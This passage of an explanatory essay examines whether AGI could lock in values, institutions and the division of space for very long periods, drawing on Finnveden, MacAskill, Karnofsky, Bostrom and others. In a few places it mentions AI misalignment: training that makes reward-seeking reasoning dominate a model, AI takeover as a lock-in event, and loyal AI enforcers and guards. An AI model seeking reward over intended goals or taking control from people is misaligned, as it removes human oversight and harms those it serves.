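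The paper lists three signs that a system has drifted. Its judgement might plainly contradict the recorded values. A less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, might be sure that the system had broken a rule it never wanted broken. Or different copies might reach different verdicts because of something irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

These tests can't always distinguish corruption from moral progress. An eighteenth-century founder who believed that only men should vote might learn that a better-informed copy of himself wanted to include women, and he might be certain that something had gone wrong with the copy. On the question of copied voters, the founders' copies might split evenly even though none of them had abandoned anything. The institution's choice would then become part of its values, although it was not there at the start.

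An institution whose top priority was preventing change could avoid such questions. It could pick any tolerable answer to a dilemma, then use simple AI systems to recognise and block the argument that raised the dilemma. It could also ban philosophy or, if necessary, halt all technological and social change so that no new cases arose. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values might last if the institution kept people from examining it too closely.

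Stagnation makes the argument more secure, but an institution that stopped inventing too early could never leave the Earth, which will support complex life for only another one or two billion years. The authors also allow that all institutions that take philosophy seriously might eventually reach similar conclusions. In that case, only those that refused to think about certain questions could keep very different values. The worst lasting states might then be easier to bring about than a wide choice of good ones.

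Lock-in requires only that far fewer outcomes remain likely, so unsettled cases do not by themselves prevent it. An institution could permanently impose one religion and still leave many other matters open. But the more the institution has to decide for itself, the less its founders can predict about the future they are creating.

Developers find it hard to fix an AI system's goals, partly because reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that did not affect the score became more common when it tended to accompany successful actions and less common when it accompanied unsuccessful ones. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that varied enough training could make reasoning about how to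 earn reward dominate a model's behaviour, even if such reasoning was rare at first. The AI company Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, outlined in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three catastrophic risks. An institution with centuries to spare might still succeed, but the second step assumes a much better understanding of how training shapes goals than anyone has now.

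### Keeping control

The third step begins with a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power over an entire civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's major powers agree to set one up, then ask whether anything could destroy it against its will.

Natural disasters probably could not destroy an institution run by AI systems. An asteroid or a supervolcano threatens humanity mainly because its dust could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and would not catch diseases. Biological viruses evolve because they make copying errors, but digital error correction would remove almost all such errors in computer viruses. The institution would still need to prevent people from designing new computer viruses.

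Human opponents could do little by refusing to work, because loyal AI systems would run the army, the power stations and the factories. They would have to attack, and the institution could guard against this by assigning each person an AI to watch them at all times. In 2022, the authors estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. But they report that the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. A sixfold fall would still leave the cost above 2022 world output, while a 300-fold fall would reduce it to about 2% of that output. AGI might also make the world far richer, which would make the cost a smaller share of output.

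Such complete surveillance may be unnecessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space to found a rival. It might not need to censor ideas, since disagreement would not threaten it if people had no means of rebelling. Two exceptions are knowledge of how to build better AI systems and ideas that could corrupt the institution's own. A human-level guard might not understand what a much more capable AI was doing, so the institution would have to keep the most advanced AI for itself or prevent anyone from developing it.

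The authors' main doubt concerns cybersecurity. A single attack might disable a world that ran on one connected system, but not a more divided one. Many copies of the same software would not help if they all shared a flaw, which is the same problem of shared weaknesses as before, except that an attacker would be looking for them.

An institution with absolute control over force could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting. Its founders might lock in only the voting system and a few basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability of this kind could be good, partly because it could stop anyone from locking in something worse.

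They also regard this step as solid. That is right if the institution is already dominant and has loyal AI systems, since it would then have overcome most of the obstacles that ended earlier regimes. But the claim depends on the second step, because guards that can't be trusted are the greatest danger. It also doesn't show how an institution could become dominant.

### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely if it had to. To last longer, it would have to settle other planets before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. The settlements' values need not diverge with distance, because each expedition could carry the same protected record and rules for resolving any differences if two settlements later met. If every settlement stayed faithful to that record, the institution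 could survive even if messages between settlements took thousands of years.

Aliens are the most likely source of disruption, because they could be at least as powerful as the institution. Whether its territory survived would depend on how easily they could conquer or destroy it. In one model, the first sight of another civilisation is probably billions of years away. Hanson and colleagues estimate 200 million to two billion years, which is shorter but would still allow an institution to last for a very long time before any meeting. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off all but a few dozen neighbouring galaxies. An institution that controlled such a group by then would never meet outsiders again.

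Physics sets the other limits. The second law of thermodynamics implies that usable energy will eventually run out, and no institution can outlast that. There might also be surprises, such as the Big Rip, a speculative scenario in which the expansion of space eventually tears everything apart. Standard cosmology does not predict this, but a few hundred years of scientific study is little basis for forecasting the next trillion years.

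Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. On a cautious reading of their arguments, they put the probability that this is feasible at 20% or more. This figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it applies to whether someone could build such a society. The probability that one will exist is this figure multiplied by the chance that people with enough power try to build it and succeed. If that chance were 1%, a 20% probability of feasibility would become 0.2%.

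### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky argues in a series of essays that this century may be the most important in history, because AI could automate scientific research and transform the world. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his argument. He thinks lock-in is a real possibility, but is "far from confident in the thinking here".

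Karnofsky's list of reasons that societies change overlaps with Finnveden and colleagues'. Both include the replacement of one generation by the next, which alters a society's values even if no ruler dies. Karnofsky adds that governments have never been able to monitor everything within their borders, that climates change and that resources run short. He thinks technology could greatly reduce all these sources of change, especially in a society of digital people (minds that run as software). Whoever controlled the computers could build a virtual world that reset itself whenever some key feature changed.

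The desire for improvement is another item on the list. Most governments today do not want to keep everything as it is, because they answer to people who hope for better lives. Technology could weaken this motive too, if it eventually left little to improve. But a society might keep finding new things to want, or might value the freedom to change for its own sake. Being able to stop a society from changing gives nobody a reason to do it, so the difference between what is feasible and what is likely is especially large here.

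Karnofsky points out that most of his case would hold without lock-in. This century might still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. The longtermist case depends more on lock-in, because if the change were followed by what he describes as billions of years of unpredictable developments, the expected effects of shaping it could shrink towards zero, however important the change was at the time.

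He divides possible futures into three kinds. In one, governments lock in whatever they choose. In another, competition fills the galaxy with whoever is most productive and aggressive, a predictable outcome that nobody chose. In the third, the future remains open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected diversity and even randomness. Those protections would have to last too, so a permanently open society might need some of the same safeguards as a permanent dictatorship.

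Karnofsky considers military competition the source of change most likely to persist. A government with complete control of its own territory could still be attacked from outside, and better technology would strengthen its enemies too. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one institution already dominates. Karnofsky suggests that military competition might also disappear if the major powers divided up the galaxy and agreed not to invade one another, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

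## Stability without a single ruler

Karnofsky's two suggestions, settlements that are easy to defend and a pact among the major powers, would allow values to last even if no one ever ruled the world.

### Defending a star

Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever received each one first could keep it indefinitely. Owners might sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

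An invasion fleet would have to cross enormous distances and then stop. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that fixed equipment at home can launch the fleet, but nothing at the other end will help it slow down, so it must carry its own braking fuel. By the figures for a small probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a fusion rocket slowing down from 80% of the speed of light needs a launch mass of about 450 tonnes for every kilogram it delivers. At that ratio, a 1,000-tonne invasion force would need a launch mass of 450 million tonnes.

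At the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume, launching the fleet would take about seven minutes of the Sun's output, which would not deter a civilisation that could use all the energy of a star. The defender's greater advantage is that it could use the industry of an entire star system against the 1,000 tonnes of machinery that arrived. Settlers can send a tiny self-copying machine to an empty system and wait for it to multiply, but a defender would destroy such a machine before it had built anything dangerous.

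Missiles don't need to stop at their target, and a single kilogram travelling at 80% of the speed of light would hit with the energy of a 14-megatonne bomb. Small habitats could keep changing course to dodge them, but a huge array of solar collectors could not, so a system's most productive structures might also be its most vulnerable. An attacker could destroy a rival this way without capturing anything, and perhaps send settlers later.

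Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in wars between galaxies. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* reaches a similar conclusion, though its author is not a physicist and warns that it may contain mistakes. These arguments make defence dominance plausible, but they are a weak basis for predicting who would win wars between civilisations far more advanced than ours.

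On Earth, the advantage has moved back and forth between attackers and defenders. Castles protected their owners for much of the Middle Ages, until states learned to make, move and pay for enough cannon to knock them down. Trenches and machine guns later favoured defenders again, and tanks then helped attackers break through. MacAskill accepts that defence dominance has always been temporary. The balance would stop shifting once there were no more weapons to invent, but it might settle in the attackers' favour. The first division of the stars would last only if defenders kept their advantage until that point and still had it afterwards.

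The size of the advantage matters too. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending on arms. In that situation, a civilisation could keep its stars only by matching its rivals' military strength, and would have less freedom to live as it liked.

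Even strong defences protect an owner only against force. *on owning galaxies* argues that an advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they owned in some legally binding way. A commenter on *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* notes that the rich could also pay for laws that take more from the poor.

### Dividing up space

MacAskill thinks that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AGI, partly because it would take so little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else was needed. They consider this weight reasonable because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into an oak.

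The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made from Mercury. Robots would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They would mine rock and turn it into collectors, which would beam back energy for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch would take five years to process and put into orbit. The growth is exponential, so the robots would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

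The table shows how long the finished swarm would take to power all the launches, for the 30-gram machine and for a 500-tonne one based on a cautious 1980 design.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram machine | Launch time, 500-tonne machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
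| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The result depends heavily on the machine's weight. With fusion rockets, a one-kilogram machine would need about eight days of energy and a one-tonne machine about 23 years. Nobody has built such a machine at any weight. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the necessary technology to be plausible within "the next few millennia", and MacAskill infers the much earlier date from the rapid progress he expects AGI to bring. At 80% of the speed of light, a probe would take about three million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, but people could decide who owned it long before then.

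If nobody agrees on a rule for claiming space, the first to arrive will probably keep what they take. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls this "seizers keepers" and considers it reasonably likely. It would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and whoever could travel fastest. A probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light takes 125 years to reach a star 100 light years away. One travelling at 99% takes 101 years, so it could leave two decades later and still arrive first. For a galaxy ten million light years away, the faster probe could leave more than two million years later.

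Each group would therefore have a reason to spend enormous energy on going slightly faster. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy, before counting the extra braking fuel. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that such a race could waste much of what the settlers were competing for. The race might also favour groups with "locust" values, who want only to acquire and consume resources.

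An auction would avoid most of this waste, and the sellers could share the proceeds with people who won nothing. But the richest bidders would get the most, so an unequal distribution of wealth on the day of the sale could become permanent.

A negotiated division could give everyone an equal share regardless of existing wealth or power, leave some galaxies untouched as nature reserves, and forbid owners to create beings that suffer terribly. The negotiators would have to decide whether future people and digital minds also deserved shares, and what to give people who had no interest in distant stars. MacAskill warns that a carefully designed procedure could still rest on mistaken principles. If the stars were easy to defend, later generations might find a mistaken division as hard to undo as a theft.

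All of this assumes that several independent powers still exist when settlement begins. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that claimed most of that energy first could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and then decide alone how to divide the stars.

### The end of generational change

MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die, not because they change their minds. If moral progress works the same way, ending death from old age could slow it greatly. The people alive when that happened could go on voting, owning property and running institutions for as long as those institutions lasted.

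Immortality would prevent opinions from dying out with the people who hold them, but persuasion, boredom and experience could still change people's minds. Someone who lived for thousands of years would have many more chances to reconsider, and might have to keep learning to remain useful or influential.

People could also shape the minds that come after them. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely loved the regime and didn't need to be watched. The same technology could entrench values without a dictator. If most parents made sure their children shared their morals, they could together make the beliefs of their own time permanent without meaning to.

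Finally, people might alter their own minds. This would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences would be stored in code they could edit. A religious believer might choose to be so certain that no evidence could change their mind. A party member might prove their loyalty by making it irreversible, and others might come under social pressure to do the same. Some of these changes would last because they leave the person with no motive to undo them. For example, someone might make themselves want to obey a teacher and also want to keep wanting this.

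People who could not correct false beliefs would make mistakes, and rivals who kept learning might overtake them. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed beliefs about facts would last in a competitive world. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that fixed goals would last, since someone could be permanently devoted to a religion and still be an excellent engineer. Even people with fixed false beliefs might survive if they owned a star system that nobody could take from them.

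### When inventions run out

New technology would stop disrupting society at technological maturity, when society has discovered essentially every technology it could. MacAskill expects inventions to become rarer well before then, as fewer possibilities remain unexplored. Those in power would also be less likely to lose it through a mistake or bad luck if they had advanced AI to forecast events and manage natural disasters.

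Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that the world's values might then settle down without anyone making much effort to fix them. They name four conditions that might together be enough:

- Technology is mature, so no invention can upset the existing order.
- People no longer die of old age.
- People can cheaply give AI systems any goal, and the systems reliably keep it.
- These systems are equally good at gaining resources and influence whatever their final goal is.

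They consider this combination "not very unlikely". The last condition is the most doubtful, because if some goals give an advantage, an end to invention might help those goals spread.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how competition could produce a stable future without a single ruler. In recent centuries, technology has changed so quickly that a practice could lose its advantage before it had spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have enough time to replace the others. People might also have less freedom to resist these practices. Most people today live well above subsistence because the economy has grown faster than the population. Once the economy reached its limits, population growth could lower incomes until most people could afford little beyond survival.

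### Treaties that enforce themselves

Rivals could avoid war and wasteful competition by agreeing to limit what each did, but such promises are hard to make credible. Suppose two equally strong countries want the same asteroid, and a war over it would destroy a fifth of its value. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% of the original value from fighting, while an equal division would give each 50%. But if one country will soon be much stronger, the other has little reason to trust it to respect the division later, and may prefer to fight now.

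Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the two sides could design an AI system together, give it goals that represent their compromise, and give it enough military power to enforce that compromise. In MacAskill's version, every AI system and robot in both countries' armies and police forces would be built to obey the treaty. Each side would inspect the other's systems to confirm this. The treaty could then bind both countries even after one became much stronger.

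Inspectors would need to read an AI system's real goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would also have to be sure that neither country had a hidden army of other AI systems. If both problems could be solved, the treaty might last as long as its enforcers stayed loyal. MacAskill notes, though, that countries might want a treaty with a time limit.

A treaty this strong would have much in common with a world government. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a widely shared moral code if it included ways to enforce itself. Countries bound by such a treaty could still run most of their own affairs but could no longer challenge its basic rules.

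Enforcement would be harder between distant settlements, because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy might not hear about the attack for millions of years. Under the nightwatchman proposal, every probe leaving the Solar System would therefore carry a superintelligent enforcer. The enforcer would stay more powerful than anyone in the new settlement and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop people from seizing others' star systems, creating vast amounts of suffering, or setting off a physical process that could destroy the universe, if such a process is possible. Settlers would govern themselves in all other matters.

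The proposal is meant for a future in which even rare disasters become likely. If a billion star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a catastrophe of this kind, about a thousand would produce one. Defence dominance could make matters worse, because the defences that protect peaceful societies from conquest would also make cruel societies hard to stop.

The Forethought paper acknowledges that its remedy would itself be a lock-in event, and that a bad set of rules could block moral progress everywhere. One fault could affect every settlement at once if all the enforcers had the same design, but varying the designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Its authors would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules.

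### Competition that nobody chose

Without a world government, effective treaties or a strong advantage for defenders, competition might determine the future. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, one that develops in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and almost everyone ended up with a way of life that most people would probably have rejected at the start.

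Bostrom imagines two ways this could happen to digital minds. In one, people who run as software save money by buying skills such as arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialised programs. Those who keep their minds whole are less efficient and lose out. Society may end up rich and full of complicated activity, but with nobody conscious to enjoy it. In the other, the winners are still conscious but spend all their time on dull, intense work, because time spent on friendship, music or play reduces their output. Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to trust evolution to preserve what we value, though he does not predict either outcome.

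Humour and art might survive as ways of showing off ability, much as a peacock's tail displays its health. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because many such displays help animals attract mates, while software can reproduce by copying itself. Auditors might also be able to inspect a mind directly, which would take less effort than judging its ability from its humour or art.

The outcome could last because no single group could leave it. A country that protected leisure would grow more slowly than its neighbours, which might eventually take its territory or leave it with a tiny share of the world's resources. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, for example by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient minds to support the others. He allows a partial exception for wars, in which less efficient groups might survive by making permanent alliances with the eventual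 winners, but he thinks the winning alliance would then be a singleton itself.

According to Assadi, the economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby civilisations, extends this argument to space. Settlers who used resources for anything except making more settlers would gradually lose to those who did not. Other goals would disappear, as whales' legs did. Selection among rival groups would keep changing their values until most of the universe belonged to whoever reproduced and claimed territory fastest.

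If Hanson is right, most of the values people fix in the near future will not last. Two civilisations might start with different religions or constitutions, but selection would push both towards the same way of life. A choice made now could still have a lasting effect if it determined whether anyone brought competition under control.

The main reply is that selection does not have to favour those who value growth for its own sake. A patient civilisation that wants to fill the galaxy with art can recognise that it needs resources first, expand as fast as any rival, and begin making art once all the territory has been claimed. Finnveden and colleagues' fourth condition would make this possible, because if AI systems were equally capable whatever their goals, no set of values would have an advantage.

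Even a less patient civilisation might do fairly well if the race was short. Suppose that growth is proportional to the share of output a civilisation reinvests, and that one reinvesting everything would become 10¹⁸ times larger before territory ran out. In the same time, a civilisation that spent 1% of its output on art would grow to about two-thirds of that size, and one that spent 10% would grow to less than a sixtieth of it. Spending on art would set a civilisation back further if a slightly faster rival could claim all the best territory first.

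The reply works best for goals that can wait. People who want to help those alive today, or who refuse to harm others to gain territory, would still be at a disadvantage. The reply also depends on the race ending. If rivals could always take territory from one another, even a patient civilisation would have to postpone its art forever, and the result would look much like the world of endless work that Bostrom fears. Strong defence dominance could end the race, because further growth would no longer help a civilisation take territory that others already held.

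### Drift between distant settlements

Even if no settlement could conquer another, each might change over time. Messages take years to travel between stars and can take millions of years to travel between galaxies. Settlements this isolated might diverge so much that it no longer mattered who had founded them. Careful error correction and stored minds could prevent this, but not all settlers would want to use them.

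Drift of this kind would not rule out persistent path-dependence in MacAskill's sense. He compares a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Either country's system of government might change greatly, but he thinks the expected value of the long-run future could still depend on which country dominated first. The first owners of a star system might similarly influence its later values without determining them.

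How long that influence lasts depends on the kind of drift. Suppose supporters of one value system settle 60% of the stars and supporters of a rival system settle the other 40%. If each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance per year of switching sides, then by the two-state formula the expected lead falls from 20 percentage points to less than three after a million years, and almost disappears after ten million. If the chance is one in a trillion, almost the whole lead remains even after a billion years. Early allocation therefore has a lasting effect only if settlements rarely change their values, or change them in ways that still depend on where they began.

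Dispersal could be permanent even if the settlements and their values kept changing forever. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups that set out in different directions and can never again coordinate as a whole, so they lose the chance to agree on a common set of rules.

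## How likely lock-in is, and how soon

An institution that could last for millions of years matters to present choices only if someone might build it. It must also arrive soon, or people today must be able to influence the form it takes later.

### Five views of the long-run future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin *AGI and Lock-in* with five views of what will happen to intelligent life over the next million years or more. The table's last column adds what present choices could still change if each view were true.

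| View | What it predicts | What present choices could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | How long it lasts, and how well people live until then |
| Evolution | Competition spreads life among the stars and favours whatever reproduces best | Whether civilisation survives to that stage |
| Moral convergence | Reflection reliably leads intelligent beings to one higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Whether civilisation survives to that stage |
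| Permanent unpredictability | Nobody can ever foresee what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years | Whether anyone is there to choose |
| Contingent stability | Society can settle into many different lasting forms, and early events determine which | Which form it takes |

Survival is worth most on the convergence view, if the goal that every surviving civilisation eventually pursues is a good one. It may be worth little on the evolution view if the winners have time only for work, as Bostrom fears. If the future is permanently unpredictable, better laws or values today make no foreseeable difference to it. People can make a surviving civilisation predictably better or worse over such long periods only under contingent stability.

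Finnveden and colleagues argue only that contingent stability is feasible, so competition or reflection might still push almost every civilisation into the same form. But someone who thinks Hanson is 80% likely to be right about competition can still give contingent stability a probability of 10%. Influencing which form society takes is then worth a tenth of what it would be if contingent stability were certain, which could still be a great deal.

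### Whether entry is certain in the end

Finnveden and colleagues offer a simple reason to expect society to stabilise eventually. If each year the world has the same chance *h* of entering a stable state, the chance that it has not done so after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. If *h* is one in 10,000, that chance is 37% after 10,000 years and about one in 22,000 after 100,000.

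The same reasoning makes extinction certain under a constant risk, and it has the same exception. If the yearly chances of entering a stable state fall fast enough to have a finite sum, the world may never enter one. Suppose the chance is 10% this century and halves each century after that. The chances add up to 20%, and the world has an 81% chance of never entering a stable state.

The paper's reply is that if several stable states are fairly likely now but later become permanently unlikely, something about the world must already have stabilised. For example, if the chance of a world dictatorship falls to almost zero and stays there, some lasting arrangement is presumably keeping dictators out. But that arrangement might only keep dictators out, while laws, religions and moral values keep changing in ways that nobody today could predictably affect.

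The argument also assumes that stable states can be reached. If they can't, *h* is zero, and lock-in doesn't become more likely with time. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, agrees that agents with goals have a strong incentive to preserve them, but he thinks doing so would be very difficult, especially in chaotic systems. He is unsure whether even a superintelligent civilisation would manage it.

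Even if entry is certain, it may come too late for present choices to matter. Suppose that the influence of a choice made today fades at a rate *r* per year. Averaged over all the possible dates of entry, the share of that influence left when the world enters a stable state is

*h* / (*h* + *r*)

If influence fades at a rate *r* of 1% a year, half of it remains at entry when the yearly chance of entry, *h*, is also 1%. About 1% remains when *h* is one in 10,000, and 0.01% when *h* is one in a million. Tomasik similarly warns that the goals a future civilisation finally locks in may have drifted far from present human values. The argument for eventual entry therefore gives people little reason to think they can shape the outcome unless the chance of entry is fairly high in the near future.

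### Entrenchment by steps

Lock-in might be more likely than it seems, because a regime doesn't have to become permanent in one attempt. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. A regime that can keep doing this has reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

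If the first period lasts 10 years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, *n* periods last 10(2ⁿ − 1) years in total, so 17 periods last about 1.3 million years. If the regime has a 10% chance of failing in each period, its chance of surviving all 17 is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If the chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of survival is about 81%.

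| Length of rule | Number of periods | 10% chance of failure in every period | 10% at first, halving each period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 years | 3 | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 years | 7 | 48% | 81% |
| 10,230 years | 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years | 17 | 17% | 81% |
| 1.3 billion years | 27 | 6% | 81% |

Even a steady 10% risk per period is an optimistic assumption, because the periods keep doubling in length and so the yearly risk halves each time. If the yearly risk stayed at its first-decade level, the regime would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years.

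The first decade might also be much more dangerous than this. Sandberg's estimate that authoritarian leaders rule for about 12 years on average implies a 57% chance of losing power within ten years, if the risk is constant. A regime with a 57% chance of failing in every period would have less than one chance in a million of lasting 1.3 million years. If its chance of failing started at 57% and halved each period, it would have a 23% chance of lasting that long.

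Lock-in therefore depends on whether a regime's risk of losing power keeps falling the longer it rules. For the dictators in Sandberg's data, the risk fell only for a while. MacAskill expects new technology to keep it falling, by ending ageing and providing loyal AI enforcers.

Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why gradual lock-in would be easier to start. A government could secure a few decades of stability at first and extend it later, learn to build more stable AI systems while already in power, and take centuries to decide which values to lock in. There might then be no particular moment when lock-in happened. A democratic world could take the same path by first making itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberating at length about what to do with the future.

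MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. He suggests that America's founders may even have passed it. Their Constitution has kept some of their liberal values in force since the eighteenth century, and those values could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions around them. But nobody could have predicted this at the time. France and Poland adopted their own constitutions in 1791, but both documents soon failed.

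### Why people might try

Perhaps almost nobody wants a society that can never change, but many rulers have wanted to stay in power and impose their beliefs. MacAskill gives several examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to lock in what people believe, though the English case shows that the next ruler can quickly undo the attempt.

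Some motives for lock-in are less sinister. A liberal government might entrench democracy to stop fascists from ever taking over. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with very different values might agree to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, or that people unsure of their values might want to guarantee good conditions for future debate. They expect agreement to be a much greater obstacle than cost, because AGI could make society rich enough to afford such measures easily.

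Leaders who cared only about their own lifetimes might also want far more stability than exists today. If AI systems made discoveries and decisions much faster than humans, wars and shifts of power that once took generations could happen within a year. To survive until old age, leaders might have to set up strong treaty enforcement and constant inspection of important AI systems. Once these were in place, making their rule last many times longer might take little extra effort. If medicine also ended ageing, leaders would have a selfish reason to extend their rule that long.

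Rapid change could instead make any regime harder to preserve. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, points out that technological breakthroughs have often shifted the balance of power and erased the effects of earlier actions. Advanced AI would bring an unusual number of breakthroughs at once. Leaders might therefore find stability hardest to achieve when they most wanted it. The first regimes to seek it might not be the ones that lasted.

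### Estimates for this century

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He gives this as his own view, without calculating it. Variance measures how far the possible values spread around their average. A fall of this size could come from a moderate chance of complete lock-in, or from a strong influence that leaves more than one outcome possible. For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The variance would fall by a third, on average, if this century had a one-in-three chance of completely settling the outcome and otherwise changed nothing. It would also fall by about a third if this century were certain to shift the odds to 79:21 in one direction or the other.

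MacAskill compared the likelihood of lock-in and extinction more directly in March 2025. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the future if we survive. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that attempts to improve values and institutions would have no lasting effect unless a lock-in event came soon, and asked whether MacAskill's case depended on expecting one. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely than extinction", either through AGI-enforced institutions or because star systems would be easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, but he said he had not thought about it much and that a lot might depend on what "lock-in" meant.

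The comparison also depends on what "extinction" means. The debate was about the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth, which many participants took to include AI. One commenter put the chance of this well below 1% this century, because AI systems would probably survive any catastrophe they caused. MacAskill suggested asking instead about a point of no return, at which humans and most other mammals die out and no technological species ever evolves again. He put the chance of reaching it this century at 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought AI successors probably should not count as surviving life that matters morally. He estimated that, without a well-enforced moratorium, there was a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out the biosphere this century.

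MacAskill's definition of extinction excludes a takeover by AI systems that go on to build their own civilisation. Such a takeover could be a lock-in event, because it would settle who controlled the future. If so, even someone very worried about AI could agree that lock-in is more likely than extinction. We can infer little from this ranking alone about how likely people are to make their own values permanent.

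MacAskill added in the same exchange that most of the long-term impact of present path-dependence comes from what he calls a "billiards dynamic". A choice made today affects a later lock-in event, much as one ball strikes another. For example, early laws on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space might influence a permanent arrangement decades later. Present choices can matter in this way even if lock-in is not imminent, provided their influence lasts until the later event.

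In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's essay, he gave new figures: a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He accepted that the chance of an event with *predictable* effects is lower, but not by enough to change his priorities. Another commenter asked whether he had allowed, in the first figure, for technologies that might make it much easier to destroy the world.

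He put the chance of a point of no return at 1–5%, and a year later he put the chance of a broader event that includes it below 1%, so either he had changed his mind or the figures are rough. The later figure is not an estimate of lock-in, because an event could meaningfully affect the value of the far future while leaving most outcomes open. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the more cautious claim that this century might see a lock-in of values, institutions and the distribution of resources.

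Hutchinson has a strong intuition that it is extremely hard to affect the distant future predictably, and many people have tried to cause lasting change and failed. But she suspects this intuition may be unreliable for a world transformed by superintelligence. She thinks she may have been rounding a small chance of lasting values down to zero, while treating the prevention of extinction as sure to have a lasting effect. Ben Millwood comments that people who expect humanity to reach lasting safety often think spreading through space will provide it. If it does, it might preserve ideas and social structures too.

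### When AGI might arrive

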